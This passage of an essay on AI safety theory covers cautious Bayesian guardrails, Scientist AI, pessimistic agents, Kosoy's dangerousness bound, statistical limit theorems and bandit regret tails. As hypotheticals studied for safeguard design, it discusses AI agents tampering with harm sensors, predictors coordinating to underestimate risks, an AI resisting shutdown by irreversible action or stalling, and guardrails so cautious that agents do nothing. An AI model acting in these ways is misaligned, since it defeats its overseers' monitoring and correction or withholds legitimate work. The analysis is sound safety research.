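Suppose three theories predict harm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10% for the new procedure for customer requests, and their current probabilities are 70%, 25% and 5%. The average estimate is 0.82%, so a guardrail that used the average and had a limit of 1% would allow the procedure. With α = 0.04, the cautious guardrail keeps all three theories, estimates the rate at 10% and blocks the procedure. With α = 0.1, it drops the theory that predicts 10% and allows the procedure.

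Let P(τ*) be the prior probability of the true theory τ*. The theorem is that if

α < δ · P(τ*),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail never underestimates the harm from any action at any step. The reason is that bad luck can make the true theory look implausible, but seldom by much. The chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ, for the same reason that a gambler in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever turning one pound into twenty. The true theory therefore probably stays on the list, and the highest estimate is at least as high as its own.

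This guarantee holds from the first step and does not require independent data, which an agent that chooses its own actions rarely gets. Bengio and colleagues also prove that a simpler rule works when the data are independent, but only after an unknown number of observations.

The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list, and the lower that theory's prior probability, the more cautious the guardrail must be. If the prior is one in a million and δ is 5%, α must be below one in twenty million, so the guardrail has to act on extremely improbable theories. Evidence can still remove some of them. If harm rates of 10% and 0.1% start out equally likely, about 160 harmless requests are enough to drop the 10% theory. But the guardrail is blocking the new procedure, so these requests have to come from past records, a sandbox or a person. Small payments, however many go well, can't refute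 a theory that the first very large payment will go wrong.

Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on an agent with ten options. An explosion ends the episode whenever a reward exceeds a threshold, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. When α was close to 0, where the guarantee is strongest, the guardrail blocked nearly every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent. At middling values, the guardrail did about as well as one that averages over the theories.

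A limit on the risk of each action also has to be low enough to keep the whole sequence safe. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of causing an explosion, has a 93% chance of causing at least one. With the limit at 10%, explosions were common even under a guardrail that used the true theory. To keep the total risk below 5% over a million actions, the limit would have to be about one in twenty million per action.

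Caution helps if an agent might tamper with the record of harm. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another when a sensor records it. The two agree while the sensor works, so we cannot tell from the data which is right. A rule that follows the most probable theory might use the wrong one and fail to block tampering. The cautious rule probably keeps both theories while the sensor works, so it can block the first attempt to tamper if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

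### Scientist AI

In practice, a neural network would have to estimate these probabilities, and a network with its own goals might bias its estimates. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) therefore proposes Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals, and could act as a guardrail for agents that do pursue them. Nobody can list every unacceptable behaviour, so safety rules will be open to interpretation, and Scientist AI would block an action that was too likely to violate even one plausible reading of them.

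A predictor trained on human writing might pick up human motives along with the facts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes preventing this by separating claims from facts in the training data. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data would record that the company made the statement, and the predictor would have to work out whether it is true.

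Training must also not depend on the consequences of predictions. It evaluates the predictor only against fixed data and a prior, so it never rewards an answer for changing somebody's behaviour. If a task requires an agent, developers write the goal-directed part as separate, inspectable code, and the predictor checks the actions that code proposes.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about training, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is small. To do serious harm despite the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few possible predictors do this, and the training process does not directly favour them.

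Suppose a disaster requires 20 particular errors, each with a 10% chance of occurring. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 20 occur is 10⁻²⁰, but if they have a common cause, it could be as high as one in ten. Butler and Finelli raised the same difficulty about separately written aircraft programs. The ban on feedback from consequences is meant to remove the most worrying common cause, an incentive to mislead. Other common causes may remain, and the theorem has to assume that training does not concentrate on dangerous predictors for some unrelated reason.

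The guarantee also doesn't cover misuse, or honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. It measures danger by what one could reasonably predict from the data, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data don't indicate. The 2026 paper states what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't give an algorithm for it. *AI Safety* recommends surrounding the predictor with other, partly independent controls.

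### A pessimist that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build the caution into the agent instead of a separate guardrail. Their agent ranks its world models by probability and takes them from the top until they cover more than a share β of its belief, for example 95%. Writing M_β for this set, it then follows the policy

π = argmax over π of (min over ν in M_β of V_ν^π),

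where V_ν^π is the discounted reward that policy π would earn if model ν were true. In other words, it picks the policy with the best worst case. From time to time it lets a mentor act instead, especially when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent probably never causes an event of a new kind. For any event E that is not too complex to detect, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it is at most

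(1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)).

Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true environment μ. The proof uses a second environment, μ_E, which behaves exactly like μ until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. The prior makes μ_E less probable than μ by a factor c_E. Until E happens, both environments predict the same observations, so this ratio does not change. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps μ_E in its set, and any plan that leads to E has a worst case of 0. The agent then chooses something else or defers to the mentor.

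Designers don't have to describe E, or even to have thought of it. The same kind of hypotheses that made AIXI dogmatic, so that it never tried the new procedure, also stop the pessimistic agent from causing new disasters.

The bound can require extreme pessimism. If w(μ) is one in a million and c_E is one in a thousand, getting the probability below 1% requires the agent to consider models that together hold all but one part in 100 billion of its belief. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone for a long time first, so that the agent would give the true environment far more weight by the time it takes over. A harder problem is that nobody can compute the agent's policy except for very simple classes of models.

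The theorem protects only against events that have never happened before. If the mentor has already sent a payment to the wrong account, the theorem doesn't protect against another, though it may still protect against "more than ten wrong payments in a day". Since E can be any event, the agent tends to avoid causing the first cure for a disease as much as the first disaster.

### Danger and misalignment as separate bounds

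Kosoy favours regret bounds but does not think they are enough. A regret bound measured by the user's own preferences, which Kosoy calls a misalignment bound, guarantees nothing if the user's beliefs are too complex for the AI to model. The AI might still be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe without being able to work out that it shouldn't.

Kosoy therefore proposes a second bound, on dangerousness, which rests on weaker assumptions, such as that some baseline policy is fairly safe. Take any event S that the AI could observe. Compare what happens if the baseline policy is in charge until S with what happens if the AI is. In both cases, the best policy by the user's lights takes over after S. The AI's dangerousness is

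E[utility with the baseline until S] − E[utility with the AI until S],

and it has to be low for every S.

Suppose an AI earns a company 60 in its first year by using up its customers' goodwill, then 45 in its second. The baseline would earn 50 each year. Over the two years, the AI earns more than the baseline, 105 against 100. Now suppose the best policy could take over after the first year, and would earn 100 with the baseline's customers but only 45 with the AI's. The AI's dangerousness for that event is (50 + 100) − (60 + 45) = 45. So the bound counts opportunities the AI destroys, even if the baseline would never have used them.

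It would also limit an AI's resistance to being switched off. If the baseline is to comply, and the user's stated beliefs favour the shutdown, an AI that takes irreversible action to prevent it loses value permanently. An AI that stalls loses a little value at every step, so it could stall only briefly.

The separation would let developers use a system that nobody fully understands. The system would attach a safety certificate to each action, and a simple program would check the certificate, so nobody would have to trust the parts of the system that choose actions or write certificates. Developers would need the misalignment bound only to show that the system also performs well. The separation is attractive because the most capable systems are neural networks, for which theorists have few performance guarantees.

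Kosoy is unsure whether such a bound is possible. It might be, because an AI could test its predictions of the user's answers on a random sample of questions, which gives a guarantee without any prior. It could then take only actions that these answers show to be safe, and otherwise follow the baseline. But while the AI can learn how the user would answer a question, it can't be certain that no counterargument would change the answer. If people need to hear a debate before they can judge a plan, the bound may be impossible.

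### The agent that does nothing

A harm bound is easier to achieve than a performance bound because an agent can nearly always decline to act. But this also means that a harm bound alone may be of little use. If inaction counts as harmless, an agent that does nothing satisfies the constrained MDP and passes the verifier's checks. The bandit experiment shows that this is also a practical problem, since the most cautious guardrail nearly produced such an agent.

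A separate theorem about usefulness can rule out overcaution. Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of their agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, and in the long run the agent chooses the better action more than half the time. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues likewise suggest that a mentor's demonstrations might limit overcaution.

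The safety result covers every step, but the usefulness result holds only as the number of steps grows without limit, and Cohen and Hutter know of no bound on how long the system takes to become useful. If one of the two has to be a limit theorem, it should be the usefulness result. People can see that a system isn't useful yet and carry on without it, but they may not get a second chance if it is unsafe.

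The objection is stronger when doing nothing causes harm. A self-driving car is not safe if its controller switches off on a motorway. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state, such as a simpler controller that parks the car. Designers then have to build and verify "doing nothing" as a policy. Such a backup works well for a car, which can pull over, but less well for an agent running an intensive care unit, where no state is safe for long without active treatment.

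Designers can also measure harm relative to inaction. Ammann gives the example of a specification that bounds the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. The Scientist AI guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it abstains, and blocks the action if the ratio is too high. A guardrail that lets the odds double would not block an operation just because the patient is already likely to die. But it would allow an action that raises the chance of death from 1% to about 2%, or from 50% to 67%, and many doctors would find that 17-point increase hard to accept. It would also never require the system to help. If an operation would lower a patient's chance of dying from 50% to 10%, the guardrail would allow the system either to operate or to do nothing.

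Kosoy's version handles this case better, because the baseline can be what people already do. If a hospital's current practice is to operate, an AI that leaves patients untreated counts as dangerous. But an AI that only matches current practice counts as safe, even if that practice is poor.

If a guardrail blocks too many good actions, a company will be tempted to loosen or remove it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that developers have an incentive to disregard costly safety measures. They expect the cost to fall once there are specifications and verification tools that developers can reuse for each new system. But reuse would not recover the value of the good actions that a cautious verifier blocks.

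## Does good behaviour in the limit say anything about behaviour now?

Several proposals for safe AI depend on theorems about the limit. AISI's debate research aims for them, and Cohen and Hutter's proof that their pessimistic agent becomes useful holds only in the limit. A limit theorem implies nothing about behaviour on any finite amount of data, but it would still be good evidence if procedures that behave well in the limit usually behaved well before it. Statisticians have studied this since the 1950s, and some of their examples are discouraging.

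### Hodges' estimator

Suppose we want to estimate an unknown number θ from n independent measurements, each equal to θ plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. The obvious estimate is the sample mean. Its expected squared error is 1/n whatever θ is, so n times that error, the *scaled* error, is always 1. Ronald Fisher had conjectured that in the limit nothing could beat the maximum likelihood estimate, which here is the sample mean. Joseph Hodges found a counterexample, which Lucien Le Cam published in 1953:

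- if the size of the sample mean exceeds n^(−1/4), report the sample mean;
- otherwise, report 0.

With 10,000 measurements the threshold is 0.1, while the typical error of the sample mean is only 0.01.

If θ is 0, the sample mean falls below the threshold with probability 99.8% at n = 100, and that probability approaches 1 as n grows. Hodges' estimator then gives exactly the right answer, so its scaled error goes to 0. If θ is any other number, the threshold eventually drops far below it, and the estimator almost always equals the sample mean, so its scaled error goes to 1. In the limit, then, the estimator is as good as the sample mean at every nonzero θ and better at 0.

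Now put θ at half the threshold. Wu and Zhou (2016), in *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection*, point out that the estimator must then be wrong by at least half the threshold, whatever the data. If it reports 0, it is wrong by exactly that much. If it reports anything else, the number lies beyond the threshold, which is at least as far away. The squared error is therefore at least (n^(−1/4)/2)², and the scaled error is at least

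n · (n^(−1/2)/4) = √n/4.

This is 2.5 at n = 100 (the exact figure is about 2.6), 25 at n = 10,000 and 250 at n = 1,000,000, compared with 1 for the sample mean. With a million measurements, Hodges' estimator is about as accurate at this value of θ as the mean of 4,000 measurements. The scaled error is even larger at some other values of θ, reaching about 69 near θ = 0.088 when n = 10,000.

| Measurements | Threshold | Scaled error at θ = 0 | Scaled error at θ = 0.05 | Scaled error at half the threshold |
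|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | about 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 100,000 | 0.056 | about 0 | 244 | 79 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | about 0 | 1 | 250 |

Both facts hold because the limit theorem is pointwise, meaning that it fixes θ first and then lets n grow. For θ = 0.05, Hodges' estimator does well at n = 100, falls far behind the sample mean by n = 100,000, and has caught up by about n = 300,000. Someone who compared the two estimators at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 measurements would see Hodges' estimator fall further behind each time, with no sign that it was about to recover. It does eventually recover for every fixed θ, but not uniformly. The worst value of θ moves towards zero as n grows, so at every n the estimator does badly for some θ, and its worst error relative to the sample mean's increases with n.

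A company could make the same mistake with its two procedures for customer requests. Suppose it tries each one n times and concludes that there is no difference unless the measured harm rates differ by more than n^(−1/4). This rule is consistent, but if the true rates are 7% and 2%, the company will see about 700 harms under one procedure and 200 under the other after 10,000 trials of each, and still conclude that there is no difference. It will start to detect the difference at about 160,000 trials of each.

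### Estimators that look for zeros

Nobody recommends Hodges' estimator, but statisticians have recommended other methods with the same weakness. A regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of several factors, and analysts often believe that many of the weights are zero. In 2001 Jianqing Fan and Runze Li introduced SCAD, which penalises nonzero weights and sets some of them to exactly zero. With suitable tuning, it has what they called the oracle property: in the limit, it finds the true zeros with probability approaching 1 and estimates the other weights as accurately as if an oracle had revealed where the zeros were.

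Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, proved that if an estimator finds the true zeros with probability approaching 1, its worst-case scaled error grows without bound. The scaled error of ordinary least squares, which sets nothing to zero, stays bounded. Here is the short proof for a single unknown weight.

1. If the true weight is 0, the estimator returns exactly 0 with probability approaching 1.
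2. Move the true weight to s/√n, for some fixed number s. The noise in the data also has a size of about 1/√n, so the move is too small for any test to detect with certainty. More precisely, any event whose probability approached 1 before the move still has a probability approaching 1 after it.
3. So the estimator still returns 0 almost every time. Its error is s/√n, and its scaled squared error is s².
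4. Since s can be any number, no bound holds for all weights.

The proof uses nothing about SCAD except that it finds zeros. No cleverer method with the same property can escape the result.

Leeb and Pötscher also measured the effect by repeating a simulation in which Fan and Li had found that SCAD beat least squares. The simulation had eight factors, with true weights of 3, 1.5, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 and 0. Leeb and Pötscher moved the five zero weights together, in 101 steps, from 0 to 8/√n, which is about 1.03 at n = 60 and 0.26 at n = 960, and ran 500 simulations for each setting. They reproduced Fan and Li's result when all five weights were zero, but SCAD did worse than least squares over a wide range of values between 0 and 8/√n. Its worst error was about twice that of least squares at n = 60 and about three times at n = 960. Tuning SCAD to find zeros more aggressively improved its results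 when the five weights were zero but made its worst case worse. When they dropped the tuning that guarantees the oracle property, the worst case was still about twice as bad as least squares, but it no longer deteriorated as n grew.

A factor of two or three is much smaller than Hodges' 250, and many analysts would accept it in exchange for a gain elsewhere. It is more worrying that the original test covered only one set of weights, which happened to suit the method. A limit theorem and a simulation had seemed to confirm each other, but neither covered the weights that cause trouble. Leeb and Pötscher quote Jaroslav Hájek's 1971 warning: "Especially misinformative can be those limit results that are not uniform."

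A reasonable defence of such methods is that the zeros may be real. Suppose a researcher estimates 1,000 numbers from 10,000 measurements each, and 990 of them are exactly 0 while the other ten are large. The sample means have a total scaled error of 1,000, and Hodges' estimator has one of about 10. But if the 990 small numbers are 0.05 instead of 0, the total for Hodges' estimator is about 24,760. The estimator can reduce the scaled error on any one number by at most 1, but there is no limit to how much it can increase it.

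So the defence is sound when we have independent reason to think that effects are either absent or substantial. If every θ is either 0 or at least 0.2 in size, Hodges' estimator is essentially never worse than the sample mean at 10,000 measurements or more, and its guarantee becomes uniform. Leeb and Pötscher accept that SCAD does well in this situation. They also think some form of shrinking estimates towards zero usually helps when there are many weights and little data. Wu and Zhou leave open the case of more weights than observations, where least squares has no unique answer. That case is a large part of the reason for using such methods. But all these arguments rely on facts about the problem that the oracle property doesn't provide.

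### Learning at an arbitrarily slow rate

A better method than Hodges' estimator was always available, but in classification there may be no better method. A classifier sorts cases into groups, such as harmful and harmless requests. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that some very simple classifiers, which label a new case by a vote among the most similar past cases, are universally consistent. This means that as the number of past cases grows, their error rate converges to the lowest that any classifier could achieve, whatever process generates the cases.

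Luc Devroye showed in the 1980s that no such guarantee can include a rate at which the error falls. For any learning method and any sequence of error rates that starts at 1/16 and falls to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution of cases on which the method's expected error never drops below the sequence, even though a perfect classifier exists. The sequence could stay at 1/16 until the number of examples exceeded the number of atoms in the observable universe.

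The reason is easiest to see at a fixed sample size. Suppose there are ten million equally common kinds of request, and a separate coin toss decides whether each kind is harmful. A learner that has seen a million requests has met about 9.5% of the kinds. It can only guess about the rest, so its error rate, averaged over all possible results of the tosses, is about 45%. Every learner therefore does at least that badly on at least one set of results. Yet each set of results has a perfect classifier, which is the list of those results. Combining many such lists, some made up of very rare kinds, makes learning slow at every sample size, because a learner that has mastered one list always has another to learn.

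Real requests differ from this because similar requests usually have similar consequences. Theorists can prove rates by assuming some version of that, but the rates fail if the assumption does. Kosoy's password game is a similar example for agents, since no learner can find the password quickly. These results explain why older work on general agents, which assumed almost nothing about the environment, yielded asymptotic optimality but no bound on the waiting time.

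### Calibration without knowledge

Even a guarantee that has a good rate and holds in every case can be much less informative than it looks. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on. Being calibrated seems to require some knowledge of the weather.

Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that good behaviour in the limit is no evidence about behaviour now. They treated forecasting as a game against Nature. If the forecaster uses a fixed rule, Nature can keep the forecasts miscalibrated by making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. But if the forecaster randomizes and Nature must choose the weather before the draw, the forecaster can get the stated probabilities as close as desired to the actual frequencies, whatever Nature does.

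A simple version of such a forecaster uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each forecast it keeps a balance, which is the number of rainy days that followed that forecast minus the number the forecast implied. If some balance is exactly zero, it uses that forecast. Otherwise, the balance for 0% must be positive, since it can't be negative, and the balance for 100% must be negative. So there are two neighbouring forecasts, say 30% and 40%, where the lower one has had too much rain and the higher one too little. The forecaster picks between them at random. If it rains, the balance moves further from zero if the forecaster picked 30% and closer to zero if it picked 40%. A dry day does the opposite. With the right odds the two effects nearly cancel on average, so the frequencies stay close to the forecasts, up to the gap between neighbouring forecasts.

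This forecaster never looks at the sky, but its guarantee passes the tests that Hodges' estimator fails, because it holds for every sequence of weather and includes a rate of convergence. According to *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022), the calibration error of randomised forecasters can fall in proportion to 1/√T over T days, and in general no faster.

Calibration is a weak benchmark. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One correctly alternates between 100% and 0%, and the other always gives 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but they have different Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), so the first forecaster scores 0 and the second scores 0.25. It is the sum of the calibration error and a term that measures how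 well the forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones. Calibration theorems leave out the second term.

A safety monitor could be uninformative in the same way. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a monitor that gives every request a 1% chance of harm is calibrated but doesn't help decide which requests to stop.

### Logical induction

All these difficulties apply to *logical induction*, one of the best-known results in agent foundations, the field that tries to define rational agency for machines with limited resources. *Logical Induction* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concerns a reasoner that has to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Ordinary probability theory can't handle this, because it requires a reasoner to be certain of every logical consequence of its beliefs.

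The theory treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is proved, and traders can buy and sell shares at these prices every day. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money. A reasoner that forever priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents would fail, since a trader could buy a share every day and gain 50 cents each time. *Logical Induction* constructs a program that meets this standard. The program combines more and more traders into one large trader, and each day sets prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing.

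A logical inductor's prices converge, and in the limit they form a consistent set of probabilities. That alone isn't impressive. *Logical Induction* notes that a reasoner could get every theorem right in the limit by assigning 0 to everything and switching to 1 whenever it found a proof. More interestingly, logical inductors learn patterns faster than they can prove them. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, though no proof covers all its inputs at once and checking the thousandth case might take centuries. A logical inductor will eventually assign, by day n, a probability near 1 to the claim that the nth output is 0, 1 or 2, long before the calculation finishes.

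"Eventually" leaves the same gap here as in Hodges' theorem. For every pattern and every tolerance ε there is a day N after which the inductor's probabilities are within ε of the right ones, but the definition puts no limit on N. The situation is worse for individual theorems. Anyone who knew θ could work out how long to wait with Hodges' estimator, but no program can compute a safe waiting time from a statement alone. Suppose a program could take any statement and any level below a dollar, and give a day after which the price would stay above that level if the statement were a theorem. We could then look for a proof of the statement while watching its price. If the statement is a theorem, we will find a proof. If it isn't, its price converges to something below a dollar, so we will eventually see it below some level after the day the program gave for that level. Either way we would learn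 whether the statement is a theorem, and Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for all statements.

The online post *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* complained mainly that the results are all asymptotic, and it started a long argument about whether this matters. One defender replied that much of theoretical computer science is asymptotic too, and that the algorithm was meant to prove that the desired properties can be achieved, not to be run. A critic answered that limit results are encouraging only in areas where procedures that have them usually also perform well in finite time. Logical induction does not seem to be such an area, because a waiting time cannot be computed.

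The defenders also argued that it is unreasonable to ask for uniform convergence. If two hypotheses agree until some very late date, no reasoner, human or otherwise, can tell them apart before then. And on any given day, there are true statements to which the reasoner still gives low probability. A trader programmed with one of these could make a large profit, so no single day is late enough for all traders. These arguments are correct, but they show only that the guarantee is as strong as it can be over such a broad class of traders, not that it is strong enough to use.

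A better reply is that one can limit how many mistakes the reasoner makes instead of when it makes them. The proof in *Logical Induction* contains such a limit, though the paper doesn't draw attention to it. If the kth trader on the program's list always keeps its losses below b dollars, it can never gain more than

3 · 2^(k+b) dollars.

This is an enormous sum for large k, but profits compound. Suppose the hundredth trader starts with one dollar, buys only shares that cost at most 90 cents, and reinvests all its winnings. Every successful bet multiplies its money by at least 1.11, so it reaches the limit in fewer than 700 wins. The figure is hard to interpret because the order of the list is arbitrary, but one participant suggested weighting traders by the length of their programs. The number of successful bets would then grow roughly in proportion to the length of the trader's program,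 as in the prediction market that Appel and Kosoy use for their regret bounds.

This finite guarantee weakens the criticism, but it implies little about timing. The trader gets its money back only when a proof arrives, which could take centuries. While that money is tied up, the reasoner can misprice other statements without losing money.

### What limit theorems are good for

Theorists who work with limits mostly accept these points but defend the results on other grounds, one of which is that they guide design. *New paper* (2016), MIRI's announcement of logical induction, gives the example of Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that averages over all computable hypotheses and that no computer can run. MIRI credits it with inspiring techniques that combine many models and work well in practice, and hoped that logical induction would do the same. But one of the defenders in the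 online argument, who uses logical induction in research, considers it unlikely that any practical algorithm will look much like it, partly because the daily prices are so hard to compute.

Results about limits can also rule things out, as the primality example did for the original form of debate. Similarly, "Logical Induction" cites a proof that no computable process can converge to beliefs that are consistent in a certain weak sense, open-minded about unproven statements, and certain of every general law whose instances are all true, so researchers can stop looking for such a process.

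Even so, a theorist who rejected every procedure that fails in the limit would sometimes reject the better one. Wu and Zhou give an example from regression, where analysts use rules called AIC and BIC to choose which factors to include. BIC selects the right factors in the limit, while AIC always has some chance of including a superfluous one. But the worst-case error of AIC's predictions shrinks at the fastest possible rate, and Yuhong Yang has shown that no rule can combine the two strengths. A procedure with a negligible permanent error can be better than one that is eventually right, so rejecting a procedure for failing in the limit is safe only if the failure is large enough to matter, as it is in the primality example.

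Finally, limit theorems often describe finite samples very well, and they do so when convergence is uniform. The central limit theorem, the most familiar case, implies that the number of harms in n requests is approximately normally distributed for large n. The Berry-Esseen theorem bounds the error of this approximation. For 10,000 requests and any harm rate between 10% and 90%, the approximate probability of seeing at most a given number of harms is off by no more than about 1.3 percentage points. Engineers who use the approximation in this range are relying, knowingly or not, on a finite bound.

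Outside the range, the same theorem can mislead badly. The textbook 95% confidence interval for a harm rate takes the observed rate and adds a margin based on the normal approximation. For every fixed rate strictly between 0 and 1, the interval contains the true rate about 95% of the time in the limit. But if the true rate is one in 10,000 and there are 10,000 requests, there is a 37% chance of seeing no harm, in which case the interval runs from 0 to 0 and excludes the true rate. Its real coverage is therefore at most 63%. Collecting more data does not remove the problem, because a rate of one in a million causes it again at a million requests. As in Hodges' example, the value at which the guarantee fails moves with the sample size, and here that matters for safety because the interval fails when harm is rare. The exact upper bound, about 3/n after n trials without a failure, avoids this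 problem.

### Uniformity, rate and class

These cases suggest what to ask about any limit theorem that a developer proposes to rely on:

- Is the guarantee uniform, or does the waiting time depend on something nobody knows?
- At what rate does the error fall?
- Over which class of environments do the uniformity and the rate hold, and is there independent reason to think the real one belongs to it?

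We have to ask these questions together. Hodges' estimator fails the uniformity test over all values of θ, but passes if θ cannot lie between 0 and 0.2. Universally consistent classifiers have no guaranteed rate of convergence unless we restrict the class of distributions. Foster and Vohra's forecaster passes every test, but we still need to check whether its benchmark is a good one.

Prover-estimator debate does better on this test than the label "asymptotic" suggests. Its safety result holds for every strategy Alice could use, with an explicit bound on the computation Bob needs. The claim that training will bring the two players close to equilibrium has no comparable rate, so a developer could only hope that they had done enough training.

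The difference could matter a great deal for the safety of a trained system. Suppose somebody proved that enough training removes any given kind of misbehaviour. Suppose also that n rounds of training remove only the kinds that occur in more than one in n cases. The theorem would still be true, since each kind is eventually removed. But after any amount of training, some rarer kind could remain, and the theorem would not limit how much harm it did.

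## Is a good average enough?

If an algorithm's total regret over T rounds is at most √T, it loses at most 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round on average. With rewards between 0 and 1, this bound allows a million losses of 0.001 each, but it also allows 1,000 disasters that each lose a full point.

Scaling losses to include disasters also weakens the bound on smaller losses. Suppose a wrong payment usually costs a company £100 but can cost up to £100,000. If a loss of £100,000 counts as 1, an ordinary wrong payment counts as 0.001. Over a million payments, √T is 1,000, so the bound allows the agent to get every payment wrong. Nor does the bound rule out a single loss of £100,000, because it would have to stay below 1 to do so, and √T is already 1 in the first round.

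Most regret bounds also average over runs. An expected regret of 1,000 points could mean that every run loses 1,000, or that 999 runs out of 1,000 lose nothing and the last one loses all million points. A company that deploys a single agent gets only one run, so it needs to know how likely a large loss is.

### The tail of the regret distribution

On a fixed problem, the regret of good bandit algorithms grows much more slowly than √T. Suppose two options have normally distributed rewards with standard deviation 1 and means that differ by Δ. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that any algorithm that does reasonably well on every such problem has a long-run expected regret of at least about (2/Δ) ln T. For Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, this bound is about 276.

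Two popular algorithms reach this minimum. KL-UCB scores each option by the highest average reward that is plausible given its past results, and picks the option with the highest score. Thompson sampling draws a random plausible average reward for each option and picks the option with the highest draw.

Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, proved that this optimal average comes with a heavy tail. For normal rewards, and for many other continuous ones, every algorithm that reaches the minimum satisfies

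Pr(regret > x) ≈ 1/x,

where x can be anything from a fixed power of T up to a fixed fraction of T. The chance of a regret proportional to T is therefore about 1/T. The sign ≈ compares logarithms, so the true probability may differ by a constant or by a factor such as ln T.

Expected regret equals the area under the curve of Pr(regret > x), and the area under 1/x from 1 to T is ln T. An algorithm with logarithmic expected regret therefore can't have a tail much heavier than 1/x. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a million points adds only about one point to the average, so a designer who looks only at the average has almost no reason to prevent it.

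Most runs are not like this. Fan and Glynn showed in *The Typical Behavior of Bandit Algorithms* (2022) that the usual variation in regret is approximately normal. In the example with Δ = 0.1, the agent typically uses the worse option about 2,760 times in a million rounds, with a standard deviation of about 1,050. If the normal approximation also held for extreme runs, the chance of more than 10,000 uses would be less than one in 100 billion, but by the 1/x rule it is roughly one in 10,000.

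### How a few bad results cause a large loss

The large losses come from bad luck at the start. The best option does badly in its first few trials, so the algorithm rates it as inferior and hardly ever tries it again.

Suppose that, of the two procedures for customer requests, the new one has a harm rate of 1% and the old one 2%, and that the first n trials of the new one all end in harm. After t requests, KL-UCB treats a success rate as implausible if it would have produced the observed results with a probability below about 1/t. A success rate of 98%, as good as the old procedure's, would produce n harms in a row with probability 0.02ⁿ. The algorithm therefore won't try the new procedure again until 1/t falls below 0.02ⁿ, which takes at least 50ⁿ requests.

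| Harms in a row at the start | Chance of this | Requests before the next trial, at least | Extra harms in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 2,500 | 25 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 125,000 | 1,250 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 6.25 million | 62,500 |

Each further harm makes the event 100 times less likely but makes the neglect of the better procedure last 50 times longer. The chance of using the worse procedure more than x times therefore falls roughly as x^(−1.18), slightly faster than 1/x, because ln 100/ln 50 ≈ 1.18. There is a limit to how bad a yes-or-no result can be, and harm is less likely under the better procedure.

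With normally distributed rewards, early results can be arbitrarily bad, and this brings the exponent down to 1. Suppose the better option's early average lies D below the other option's. The algorithm then tries it only about 2 ln T/D² times in T rounds. The chance that so few trials average Δ + D below their true mean is about

T^(−(1 + Δ/D)²).

For Δ = 0.1, the exponent is 4 if D = 0.1, and 1.21 if D = 1. It approaches 1 as D grows, so the most likely way to lose a lot is to get a handful of extremely bad results. An overrated bad option is much less dangerous, because the algorithm keeps using it and collecting evidence about it. To cause a large loss, the option would have to give unusually good results for most of the run, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially with T.

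This makes the failure hard to notice. Fan and Glynn proved that even in runs with large regret, the estimates for the inferior options are probably accurate. A manager who checks the old procedure's record would find a harm rate of 2%, as expected. The only wrong estimate is the new procedure's, which rests on a few early trials that nobody has a reason to repeat.

A 1/T risk matters more when there are more runs. A company that runs one agent for a million requests can probably accept a risk of about one in a million. But if 10,000 hospitals each ran a separate trial of 1,000 patients, most patients in around ten of the trials would get the worse treatment.

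### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

A loss of T with probability 1/T adds about 1 to expected regret, but about T to the expected square of regret. Fan and Glynn proved that, for any p above 1, the expected p-th power of regret grows at least roughly as fast as T^(p−1). So an algorithm with the best possible average can be very bad for someone who minds one loss of 1,000 more than 1,000 losses of 1. The effect may take a long time to appear. In the simulations for their 2022 paper, with Δ = 0.7 and up to 50,000 rounds, the formula for typical runs still predicted the standard deviation of UCB's regret well.

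The average itself is also fragile. Suppose the designer of KL-UCB assumes that rewards have variance σ², but the true variance is σ₀². The chance of using the worse option more than x times then falls as

x^(−σ²/σ₀²).

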